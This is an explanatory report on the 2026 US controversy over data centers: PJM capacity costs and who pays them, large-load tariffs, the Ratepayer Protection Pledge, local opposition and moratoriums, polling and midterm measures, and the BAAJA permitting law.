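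Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion of the July 2026 total, or 38%. He put their share of the last four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46%. The $6.3 billion comes to about $94 for each of the 67 million people in PJM's territory, though businesses will pay much of it. Part of the cost is for data centers that don't exist yet, which accounted for $6.2 billion in the December 2025 auction, according to Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction*.

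The monitor gets its estimates by comparing the actual auction with one that has no data centers in the forecast. This is a reasonable way to measure their effect, but it doesn't make them the only cause, because adding the same amount of supply would have lowered the price much as removing the data centers does. If the data centers had never come, some old plants might also have closed, so the real saving would probably have been smaller than estimated.

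Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros blame PJM more than its customers in *Full of Cold Air* (2026), written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry. They reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in the model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both they and the monitor may be right, since a badly designed auction makes each extra gigawatt of demand more expensive.

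### What has driven retail prices

Nationally, residential electricity rates rose 33% between 2019 and 2025, but most of that was general inflation. After adjusting for inflation, the average price across all customers was 3% higher than in 2019 and 6% lower than in 2010, according to Utility Dive's (2026) summary of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's July 2026 update. The increases were concentrated in a few places. Inflation-adjusted prices rose by more than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in California, where utilities spent heavily to prevent wildfires, and by more than 2 cents in New Jersey and Maryland.

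*Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, compares price changes across states to separate the causes. Prices tended to fall in states where electricity use grew and to rise where it shrank, as in the first half of the worked example. *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group, reports that this still appeared to hold in states with many data centers. It explains that new supply was fairly cheap in those years and that most of the growth in costs came from wires.

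There are two reasons for caution about this finding. First, companies prefer to build where power is cheap, so low prices may attract demand as well as result from it. Second, the all-in price that Brattle's Ryan Hledik uses in *The Role of Load Growth in Electricity Price Trends* (2026) divides total bills by total use, so it can fall even when no household pays less. If households use 10 TWh at 15 cents per kWh and a data center then buys 5 TWh at 9 cents, the average falls to 13 cents while households still pay 15.

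### Why the estimates differ

The laboratory and the market monitor studied different places, periods and prices. Many states had spare power plants in 2019 and could serve new customers cheaply. PJM now has too little capacity, so new demand raises the price everyone pays. The laboratory's data also stop at the end of 2025, only seven months after PJM's higher capacity prices took effect. Its researchers warn that past experience may not be a guide to the future, and give PJM as their example.

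Household budgets fit this explanation fairly well. The share of income spent on electricity fell in 23 states between 2019 and 2025. It rose most in Washington, D.C., Pennsylvania, California and Maryland, all of which except California are in PJM. More increases are likely in many states, because utilities requested $18 billion in rate increases in 2025, and regulators had approved 64% of the dollar value of such requests since 2021.

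### Special tariffs for large loads

A tariff is the list of prices and conditions that a regulator approves for a group of customers. A large-load tariff typically requires a data center to sign a long contract, put up collateral and pay a minimum amount even if it uses little power. AEP Ohio's tariff, which the state approved in July 2025, makes new data centers pay for at least 85% of the electricity they request, for up to 12 years. Requests to the utility then dropped from about 30 GW to 13 GW, probably because many of them were speculative.

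These tariffs can recover the cost of a substation or of a plant the utility owns, but they do little to limit the regional capacity price. A data center in Ohio can pay for every wire it uses and still make capacity more expensive for a household in New Jersey. To prevent that, the data center would have to add enough new supply of its own or use less grid power at peak times.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

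In his State of the Union address in February 2026, Trump announced a pledge by technology companies to protect other electricity customers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on 4 March, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their data centers and to cover the cost of delivering it. The American Public Power Association reported that they also promised to pay for the supply and equipment reserved for them, whether used or not.

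The pledge is not legally binding, and Inside Climate News pointed out that utilities and regulators would have to make it work. In July the White House added more than 200 signers, including 23 governors, more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 data center developers, according to MeriTalk. Engadget's *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers* reported that the governors were all Republicans and that there was no apparent penalty for breaking the pledge. The utilities' signatures may matter more than the technology companies' because utilities write the tariffs that regulators approve. In the White House's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), for example, Oklahoma Gas & Electric tied its commitment to a large-load tariff it had already proposed.

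Bowring told Utility Dive that companies could not keep the pledge in PJM under its current rules, because the auction combines their demand with everyone else's. A company might pay for a new gas plant, but if the plant opens three years after the data center, other customers pay the higher capacity price in the meantime. Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own generation where they can. PJM would hold a separate auction for the rest, with 15-year contracts, so that only data centers would pay for capacity bought for them.

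### Federal regulators and the emergency purchase

FERC's June 2026 order on large loads left grid operators to reform their own connection rules. PJM's most disputed cost question that summer concerned an emergency purchase of capacity, which it calls a backstop. On 31 July, PJM asked FERC for permission to buy the 6,831 megawatts that its last auction had failed to secure. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that the plan relied on states to protect their retail customers from the costs.

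Maryland's consumer advocate thought PJM's plan to buy power could cost the state's customers as much as $562 million (Azhar, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*, 2026). It objected to making 15-year commitments based on very uncertain forecasts. In late September, FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026). PJM filed a new version on 29 October, and bidding is due to open on 1 March 2027 (Marcellus Drilling News, *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart*, 2026). FERC's commissioners had criticized PJM in April for planning to wait until March 2027 (Energy Central).

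A similar dispute broke out over the next regular auction, scheduled for 9 December 2026. *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (Focal News, 2026) reports that consumer advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio asked FERC to postpone it and order a separate auction for data centers. PJM replied that this was too big a change to make in less than two weeks and that the price cap already protected customers. It also warned that leaving data centers out of the forecast could make the grid less reliable. That would be a serious problem if the data centers then opened and PJM could not cut their power. BAAJA, signed six days before the auction date, has its own rules on what data centers must pay.

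### The abundance answer: build more supply

People in the abundance movement tend to blame high bills on too little supply. Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made similar arguments after Trump announced the pledge. In Washington Technology's *Lawmakers from both parties back data center permitting reform*, Auchincloss predicts that technology companies would gladly build their own power plants if they could get permits and grid connections. Budd wants the country to add about 85 GW a year, roughly what developers already planned for 2026.

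PJM's experience gives this argument some support. PJM (2025) reported in July that more than 46,000 megawatts of projects it had approved were still unbuilt. If just 15% of that capacity were available when the grid is strained, it would provide 6,900 megawatts, enough to fill the gap in the 2026 auction. PJM attributed the delays partly to permits but also to supply chains and changing project economics.

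Some of the other obstacles are PJM's own rules. PJM now holds its auctions about two years before delivery, which is too late for a developer who has yet to order a gas turbine. It also guarantees a price for only one year, while a power plant takes decades to pay off. PJM itself concluded in May 2026 that a market designed this way cannot secure enough supply, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026). This fits the broad abundance claim that bad rules cause shortages, but changing NEPA would not change PJM's auction rules.

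More supply would eventually lower prices, but it would not resolve who pays while the plants are under construction, and a family in Baltimore has power bills due before 2031. Both sides could accept a rule that data centers pay for the supply they need, combined with reforms that let them build it quickly.

### The critics' answer: households carry the risk

A utility builds plants and lines that last for decades, and demand for AI may not last as long. In the worked example, suppose the utility builds the new plant and line but the data center never opens. The remaining customers have to cover all the costs:

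$1,400 million ÷ 20 TWh = 7 cents per kilowatt-hour

That is $210 a year more than the household paid at the start. A tariff that makes the data center's owner pay 85% of the extra $400 million would leave $60 million for everyone else, and the rate would be 5.3 cents. But this protection ends with the contract. Meta's contract with Entergy for the three gas plants in Louisiana reportedly runs for 15 years, about half the working life of a gas plant. A contract also protects other customers less if the data center's owner goes bankrupt, which is why collateral matters.

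Jake Higdon, who runs a project that promotes industrial zones around data centers, cites a forecast that 30% to 50% of the data center capacity planned for 2026 would not open that year. Higdon (2026) also warns that utilities receive requests for "phantom" data centers that may never be built, and that a crash could spread from technology companies to the power sector. He wants technology companies to supply more power than they use, so that nearby factories can share it and will still need it if the data center closes.

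The fall in AI shares in late 2026 made this worry more concrete. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. A longer slump would make it harder to raise money for the data centers that utilities are preparing to serve, though companies may still finish the projects they have started, and lower share prices don't reduce the electricity that existing data centers use.

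Forecasts had already begun to change. Utilities in PJM lowered their estimates of large loads in the fall, and the emergency purchase could shrink from about 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630, according to analysts cited by Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. That report appeared two days before the sharp fall on 5 November, so the fall cannot explain the revision. PJM had originally planned to collect bids by 21 October. If it had bought all 6,831 megawatts at the July auction price, the extra 6,201 megawatts would have cost:

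6,201 megawatts × $325 × 365 days × 15 years ≈ $11 billion

Some of that would still have been useful, because PJM is short of reserves and factories, electric cars and later data centers could use some of the new plants. The loss would be larger in a region where no other demand for power is growing, or for a transmission line built to serve one cluster of data centers. A data center owner that pays for its own on-site plant bears most of the loss.

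## 2026: Local opposition and data-center moratoriums

Data centers became very unpopular in 2026, and fear of higher power bills was only one reason. Hundreds of towns and counties restricted them, and New York and Texas paused permits. Much of the abundance movement had argued that AI made faster building urgent, so the backlash also threatened the rest of its program.

### How opinion changed

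In October 2026, 71% of registered voters opposed a new data center near where they live, up from 42% the year before, according to Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, asked 2,500 voters whether they would support or oppose one. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that the wording stayed the same from August 2025 to August 2026. Over that year opposition rose from 42% to 51% in February, about 70% in May and 75% in August.

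Other pollsters found the same trend, though sometimes at different levels. In March, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their local area, 20 points above Heatmap's February figure, and 53% opposed a nuclear plant there, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. The gap between the two polls may come partly from how pollsters treat people with no firm view. A quarter of respondents chose "neither" in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), which put opposition at 61% in early summer, up from 49% in the spring. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October.

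In May, a poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, found 38% in favor of a data center near their home and 34% against, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Heatmap's figure for opposition that month was about twice as high, and a neutral option alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The trend within each pollster's results is therefore better evidence than any single percentage. Milltown also found that only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home, so most were not reacting to one nearby.

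### What people object to

In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centers to explain their view in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth worried about traffic, crowding or the loss of land, and a similar share about economic costs, such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were about AI itself. Among people who wanted a data center, 55% mentioned jobs.

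Higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centers in a survey of 1,952 registered voters that OpenAI paid for just before the November election. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that 23% named bills, 15% harm from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water. These results are hard to compare with Gallup's, because Gallup asked only opponents and polled them six months earlier. "Harm from AI" can also mean lost jobs or chatbots that mislead children, so the share of voters thinking mainly of frontier risk was probably well below 15%.

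A Harvard survey of 1,000 people in November 2025 suggests that electricity bills matter less than quality of life in support for data centers. People who expected a data center to lower power prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). About half of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for expectations about pollution, jobs, growth and the quality of local life. Quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor. But "quality of life" is close to an overall verdict on the project, so its link to support is unsurprising. The survey also predates most of the rise in opposition.

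Evidence conflicts on how much of the opposition is about AI. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months, but people's expectations of AI and their wish for more regulation hardly changed, so growing fear of AI can't explain the rise. Heavy users of AI had a much better opinion of it than non-users, yet they were almost as likely to oppose a data center nearby.

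The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia, used a randomized experiment to compare data centers with landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants, and reached a different conclusion. It found that people judged the other facilities on their own merits, but with data centers they were "passing judgment on the AI industry at large." Both findings could be true, since people may have distrusted AI companies for some time and only learned this year that those companies wanted to build near them.

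Safety rules might win over some opponents. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that polls Americans about advanced AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about a local data center with no AI-specific rules, and 57% opposed it. When the same data center came with safety guardrails, opposition fell to 38% and 47% would allow it, according to the institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026). However, "guardrails" is an appealing word, and a promise of lower bills might have reduced opposition just as much.

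### Disputes in Ohio, Missouri and Pennsylvania

In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers. Residents gathered enough signatures to put the four rezonings on the November ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn all four rezonings, Lundry reports.

Voters in Independence, Missouri, turned against the city council after it approved a data center for the AI cloud company Nebius by five votes to four and added generous tax rebates. Two of the five members who voted for it were up for reelection, and both lost their primaries. On 1 September, 68% of voters chose to recall a third member, according to *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026).

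In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, the developer NorthPoint offered residents $10,000 each in connection with a project linked to Amazon. Residents compared the offer to a bribe, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). Trump endorsed such payments in October and called them a "dividend." In Heatmap's poll that month, most respondents said they would refuse any amount. Among those who would take money, the median figure was about $10,000.

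People were more willing to bargain when the payment was a tax rebate that their local government had negotiated. The median person who did not already support a data center wanted $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million or would not accept at all, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). It estimates the cost of paying everyone in a median-sized county:

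$10,000 × 24,000 residents = $240 million

That is less than half of what Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt data center, so a developer could afford to pay if paying would prevent the delay. Judging by Hazle Township, though, an offer can also make people more suspicious.

Very conservative places have had disputes too. Residents of Box Elder County, Utah, have fought a proposed data center, and most Utahns oppose having one in their neighborhood, according to KSL's *New polling reveals Utahn's opinions on data centers in their neighborhoods*. Heatmap reported that Missouri's Republican governor and the White House celebrated a $15 billion Google project in Montgomery County while local people were suing the county over an Amazon data center planned across the road.

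### Moratoriums and the lawsuits against them

A moratorium stops a government from accepting applications or issuing permits for a set time, usually while officials write new rules. Heatmap counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data centers by August 2026. Brookings (2026) counts at least 100 local moratoriums, a narrower category. Seattle's one-year moratorium, which began in June, covers new data centers above 20 megavolt-amperes, roughly the load of 16,000 homes, according to The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026). One council member who voted for it said she would halt AI development entirely if she could.

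Maine's legislature passed the first statewide pause, for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause in June. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it and ordered a narrower one in July. The state will not issue discretionary environmental permits for data centers for up to a year while it studies the environmental effects of data centers in general, except for applications it had already accepted as complete. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered a temporary freeze in August.

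Several developers have sued. DC Blox, which wants to build next to Nashville's zoo, claims that the city wrote its moratorium to stop that one project, violating the company's constitutional rights to due process and equal protection. Another developer has sued Wixom, Michigan, over its moratorium, and the real estate firm Thor Equities is suing Urbana, Ohio, for rejecting its project, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026).

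These cases may be hard for developers to win. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, and courts usually accept economic rules that have any reasonable basis. Lawyers who represent developers think their best chance is against a government that singled out data centers under political pressure, without evidence. But a developer can sometimes get a moratorium lifted without winning in court. Hill County passed the first countywide moratorium in Texas in May, the company behind an $80 million project sued, and the county had dropped the moratorium by mid-July. A small county may not be able to pay for a long case in federal court.

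### The federal proposal

In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would pause construction nationwide. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) quotes them calling it a "reasonable pause." Sanders's main objection is that AI threatens working people. When he first called for a moratorium in December 2025, he argued that it would give democracy time to catch up and keep the richest 1% from taking all the benefits. He has also warned that people could lose control of very advanced AI.

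The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues that local bans are not enough, because a data center can raise bills across a utility's whole territory and a developer can move. One project that met resistance in Memphis went across the state line. This is a good argument for national rules on who pays, but it does not by itself require a moratorium.

Moratoriums were popular in polls. In Heatmap's May poll, 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans supported a national moratorium. Milltown found 49% in favor and 16% against. OPB (2026) reported that 66% of Oregon voters backed a temporary halt to construction, and even more, 89%, wanted safety tests and state monitoring for the most powerful AI models.

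Jacobin, a socialist magazine, nevertheless called blocking data centers a "tempting shortcut" and preferred democratic control over how AI develops. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that Sanders accepts the companies' forecast of labor-saving machines but treats it as bad news, when such machines could free people from dull and exhausting work.

### The right and the midterm elections

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also attacks AI as a threat to working people, Axios notes. Nearly 55% of people who identify with Trump's MAGA movement want companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27% want a pause. Yet only 29% would support a data center within ten miles of their home, according to a CNBC poll in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). In August, the populist commentator Cortes warned fellow conservatives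 in *Data Centers, Polling, November Elections, and the Way Forward* (2026) that data centers were "about as popular as cancer." His Wisconsin poll put approval at 19%.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers. The side that wanted to restrict them won 46, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Lundry, who tracked all the results, groups them by what the measure asked:

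| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restricting data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Approval of a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size | 14 | 71% |
| New procedures that don't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required a developer seeking a tax break to post a bond, and 87% voted for it. The side favoring restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected requiring an independent review and public hearing for large industrial projects. These places don't represent the country as a whole, since many were already fighting over a project. But these voters were much more eager to stop data centers than to add procedures for construction in general.

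Democrats did very well in the 2026 midterms, often by attacking data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio." In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt new data-center approvals in the state.

It is less certain how many votes the issue moved. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but far more said the same about corruption and the cost of living. In the survey for OpenAI, the answers depended on the wording. Pollsters asked half the sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced them, and 57% said "a lot" or "some." They first gave the other half the chance to say that these positions had no influence, and only 33% of that group reported any. Just 3% of the whole sample named data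 centers as their most important issue. Lundry concludes that this was an election about affordability, in which data centers were something voters could see and vote against.

### How abundance writers and politicians responded

Some abundance writers see the opposition as the usual resistance to building. In February, Yglesias (2026) wrote in *I’m not convinced the “A.I. backlash” is real* that "Data center skeptics are worried about local impacts, not A.I." In August, the economist Noah Smith argued against bans in Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*.

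A Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters fits this view. They split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, but 65% opposed one in their own town. Housing advocates know this pattern well, since people often accept something as long as it goes elsewhere. National polls fit this view less well. By late August, 51% of Americans thought new data centers were bad for the country and only 20% thought they were good, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026). In September, Yglesias sounded less sure of the facts. In *There’s an awful lot we don’t know about data centers* (2026), he describes looking for the number of data centers built in 2025 and concludes, "I could not find an answer to this seemingly basic question."

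Many politicians would rather make data centers pay more than stop them. Hochul presented New York's pause as a way of "ensuring that when companies succeed because of New York, New Yorkers succeed too." Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois paused tax breaks for data centers and asked for a law on their water use, energy use and nondisclosure agreements. Abundance versions of the same idea include Auchincloss's suggestion that technology companies build their own power plants and Higdon's plan for industrial zones where nearby factories share the power. These proposals address complaints about bills and jobs but do little for people who object to the noise or distrust AI companies.

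The movement's critics doubt that data centers belong in its program. The New Republic describes a "deep techno-optimist, pro-AI undercurrent" in abundance thought that predates Thompson's 2022 essay. It cites Cheri Bustos, a former Democratic congresswoman who lobbied for Oracle and OpenAI and then started a centrist group that adopted the abundance agenda.

People who care mainly about housing or clean energy have a practical reason to agree with the critics, because data centers are less popular than either. In an August poll for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors data centers, 58% supported new housing and 15% opposed it. Solar farms, wind farms and roads also had more supporters than opponents. Data centers were the only kind of project with more opponents than supporters, 46% to 26%. The foundation's president, Daniel Castro, says that "Data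 centers are to AI what highways were to the automobile." But the poll suggests that Americans still want to build most things, and that presenting a reform as help for data centers will lose people who would have supported it for housing or solar power.

The backlash also weakens one of the movement's standard arguments. Klein had defended limits on hearings and lawsuits because the people who use them are unrepresentative. That may be true of a hearing full of angry neighbors, but it is much harder to argue about a referendum in which 80% of voters reject a project. Abundance advocates can still reply that people elsewhere who would benefit have no vote in Wilmington. That reply supports moving the decision to a higher level of government, and by the fall of 2026 environmental groups were telling Congress that BAAJA would do this to benefit data centers.

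## Late 2026: The federal permitting law

President Trump signed BAAJA on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Many candidates had run against data centers in the midterm elections a month earlier. The law changes how federal agencies study projects, how long opponents have to sue, who can approve long power lines and what data centers pay toward the grid. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive permitting bill yet.

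### From the SPEED Act to BAAJA

Congress had made no major change to federal permitting law since the Energy Policy Act of 2005, according to the Rhodium Group study *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026). Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia tried twice to change it. His first bill failed in December 2022 as an addition to the annual defense bill. His second, written with the Republican John Barrasso, passed committee 15 to 4 in 2024 but never reached the Senate floor.

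The next attempt began in the House in July 2025, when Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, and Jared Golden, a Maine Democrat, introduced the SPEED Act, which dealt mostly with NEPA. The bill would have narrowed the effects that agencies must study, given opponents 150 days to sue and limited courts' power to cancel a permit because of a flawed study. The House passed it 221 to 196 in December 2025.

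By then abundance groups and data center companies were lobbying together. The Foundation for American Innovation hosted a coalition letter on permitting reform, and its signers included the Institute for Progress and the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association. The letter is better evidence of an alliance than the AI Now Institute had when it called the abundance agenda a convenient tool for AI companies. But the Institute for Progress had wanted faster permits for years, so the letter doesn't show that either side was using the other.

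A bill that only changed NEPA could do little for transmission, because states approve most power lines. Senate Democrats also wanted protection for wind and solar projects, whose permits the administration kept blocking. Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico broke off talks in December 2025, when the Interior Department halted five offshore wind farms. They later resumed talks with two Republican committee chairs, Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Mike Lee of Utah. On 30 September 2026 the four introduced a 417-page bill that combined changes to NEPA with new rules on transmission, permits already issued, and data centers' electricity costs.

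### How Congress voted

The Senate put BAAJA into H.R. 2347, a short tax bill for survivors of sexual abuse that the House had passed in April. The tax change remains as the law's last section. Senators agreed to take up the bill on 10 November, a week after the midterms, and voted 65 to 31 to end debate on 18 November, according to LegiList's *HR 2347* (2025). The Senate passed it the next day, 62 to 33.

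Fifteen Democrats voted for the bill, including their leader, Chuck Schumer (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). Two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Josh Hawley of Missouri, voted against it. Hawley had earlier asked Trump to stop the Grain Belt Express, the kind of interstate power line that the bill aims to make easier to build.

The House approved the Senate's version on 1 December by 249 votes to 176. The majority included 202 Republicans, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). About 22% of the Democrats who voted supported it (46 for, 165 against). According to DiGangi's *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist* (2026), some Democrats thought the party should not accept the bill's changes to environmental law and to state and tribal authority, while others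 thought no better deal was possible with a Republican president.

Labor unions helped divide the Democrats. The AFL-CIO and the largest building trades organization had endorsed the bill, and Heatmap News' *13 Thoughts About the Permitting Reform Law* (2026) describes the vote as a break between a faction of Democrats and the environmental groups that used to count on them. Manchin and Barrasso attended the signing, but Whitehouse and Heinrich did not.

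### What had already happened to NEPA

Congress and the Supreme Court had both limited NEPA in the three years before BAAJA. Congress did so in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, a deal to raise the federal debt limit. The act gave agencies one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years to finish a full impact statement, and it limited the length of both. It also narrowed the circumstances that require a review and put a single lead agency in charge when several are involved.

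The court case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned a planned 88-mile railroad that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A federal appeals court had thrown out the railroad's approval because the government had not adequately studied the extra oil drilling and refining the line would encourage. In May 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that an agency does not have to study the effects of separate projects and that judges should defer to the agency on how much detail a study needs. By that reasoning, an agency that reviews a gas pipeline may not have to study the data center that will burn the gas.

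Some of BAAJA repeats earlier court rulings. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the revised text that the four sponsors filed, states that a NEPA study is "an informational document" and that NEPA does not require any particular outcome. Putting this into a statute makes it harder for a future court to rule differently.

### Shorter environmental reviews

BAAJA sets deadlines of one and two years for environmental reviews. These match the limits set in 2023, so their effect depends on whether agencies now meet them. In 2024 some very slow impact statements pulled the average well above two years, and projects like those would benefit most if agencies met the deadline. An unusual enforcement provision bars an agency's head from traveling away from the office if the agency causes a delay or dispute that it can't resolve, according to a summary by ENR and EPW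 Democrats, the minority members of the two Senate committees that wrote the bill.

Other changes let agencies avoid the longer kinds of review. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) explains several of them:

- An agency can combine two or more categorical exclusions for one project. If one exclusion covers a substation and another covers an access road, the agency can approve both without a detailed study. It can't combine overlapping exclusions that depend on size, which should stop it from using a 20-acre exclusion twice to clear 40 acres.
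- A state or tribal review can replace the federal one if it does the same job.
- Once the lead agency has decided how much study a project needs, the other agencies have to accept its decision.
- A developer can request a full impact statement instead of the shorter assessment, perhaps because a fuller study is easier to defend in court.

BAAJA also removes more projects from NEPA's coverage entirely, such as transportation projects that receive less than $10 million from the federal Department of Transportation. Agencies have 180 days to rewrite their procedures, so few of these changes will affect a data center before mid-2027.

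### Lawsuits and permits already issued

Opponents of a project now have 150 days to sue under NEPA, down from the usual six years, or two years for large projects in a federal program that coordinates permits. People who know about a project usually sue soon after its approval, so the change may matter most to lenders, who dislike financing a project that someone could still challenge years later. It hardly matters for an interstate pipeline's main federal certificate, because opponents already had to ask FERC to reconsider within 30 days and then sue within 60 days of its answer.

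The law also changes who can sue and where. People who did not take part in the public comment period generally can't sue later, unless that period ended before the law took effect. NEPA cases about gas pipelines and other projects under FERC's main statutes go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Most others go to the appeals court for the region where the project is. Many NEPA cases used to start in a district court, so this removes a round of litigation. It also prevents pipeline opponents from taking a NEPA case to a more favorable court, such as the appeals court in Richmond that delayed the Mountain Valley Pipeline.

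The most important part of the deal for the abundance movement's climate wing was protection for permits that agencies have already issued. One section of the law covers maintaining permits held by private developers and other non-federal sponsors. Other sections cover fair treatment for specific types of projects and unreasonable delays.

How much this helps wind developers depends on how quickly a court enforces it. When the administration stopped offshore wind farms in 2025, work did not resume until courts allowed it. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argues in *BAAJA Electric Sector Modeling* (2026) that studies of the bill ignore the possibility that the administration will "continue to flout the law."

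### Power lines, pipelines and water

BAAJA gives the federal government more power over the states in approving transmission. Congress first let FERC approve some interstate lines in 2005, but only in corridors that the Department of Energy had designated. FERC approved no lines this way in the next 20 years. BAAJA expands FERC's authority to issue construction permits. If the Grain Belt Express had qualified for such a permit, one federal decision might have replaced more than a decade of state hearings and lawsuits.

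Federal review also takes longer for power lines than for pipelines. King and colleagues report that the median impact statement took 34 months for a transmission project and 15 months for a pipeline. The comparison covers 53 transmission reviews and 35 pipeline reviews that began in 2010 or later. Most of them probably predate the 2023 deadlines, so the current difference may be smaller.

BAAJA codifies FERC's Order No. 1920, a 2024 rule that requires regional planners to look at least 20 years ahead and decide in advance how to divide the cost of new lines. This prevents a future FERC from repealing those requirements without an act of Congress. The law also bans rights of first refusal, which let an existing utility claim a new line in its territory before competitors can bid.

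Two other sections could help sooner. One covers work along existing routes, such as putting higher-capacity wires on existing towers, and the other aims to speed up the connection of power plants to the grid. At the end of 2025, more than 2,000 GW of generation and storage was waiting for a connection, though developers will never build some of these projects. Renewable energy and storage made up 85% of the total. Kenny Stancil had criticized the abundance movement for emphasizing NEPA when this backlog was the larger obstacle to renewable energy, and the bill partly addresses that objection.

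Under the Clean Water Act, a state can stop a federally approved project, such as a gas pipeline, by refusing to certify that it will meet water quality standards. New York did this to the Constitution Pipeline in April 2016, about 16 months after FERC had approved it, and the developers eventually gave up. One of BAAJA's main changes for pipelines is to narrow what a state may consider when deciding whether to certify a project. The law also limits the time for reviewing permits to fill wetlands and removes federal permit requirements for oil and gas drilling on nonfederal land. These changes should make gas easier to produce and deliver.

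### What data centers must pay

BAAJA directs FERC to write rules that make large data centers cover their electricity costs and any grid upgrades that serve them. Unlike the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, the rules will be binding. States can use the money to lower other customers' rates and can adopt further protections, which the law calls a "Ratepayer Protection Floor." Utilities will also have to report their electricity sales to data centers separately, which should make forecasts easier to check.

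The best available estimate of the cost is in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), which projects that data centers will pay about $55 billion for transmission, $35 billion more than they might under current policy. Heinrich's office describes this as the total for the next decade. The consultancy Grid Strategies carried out the study with support from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures.

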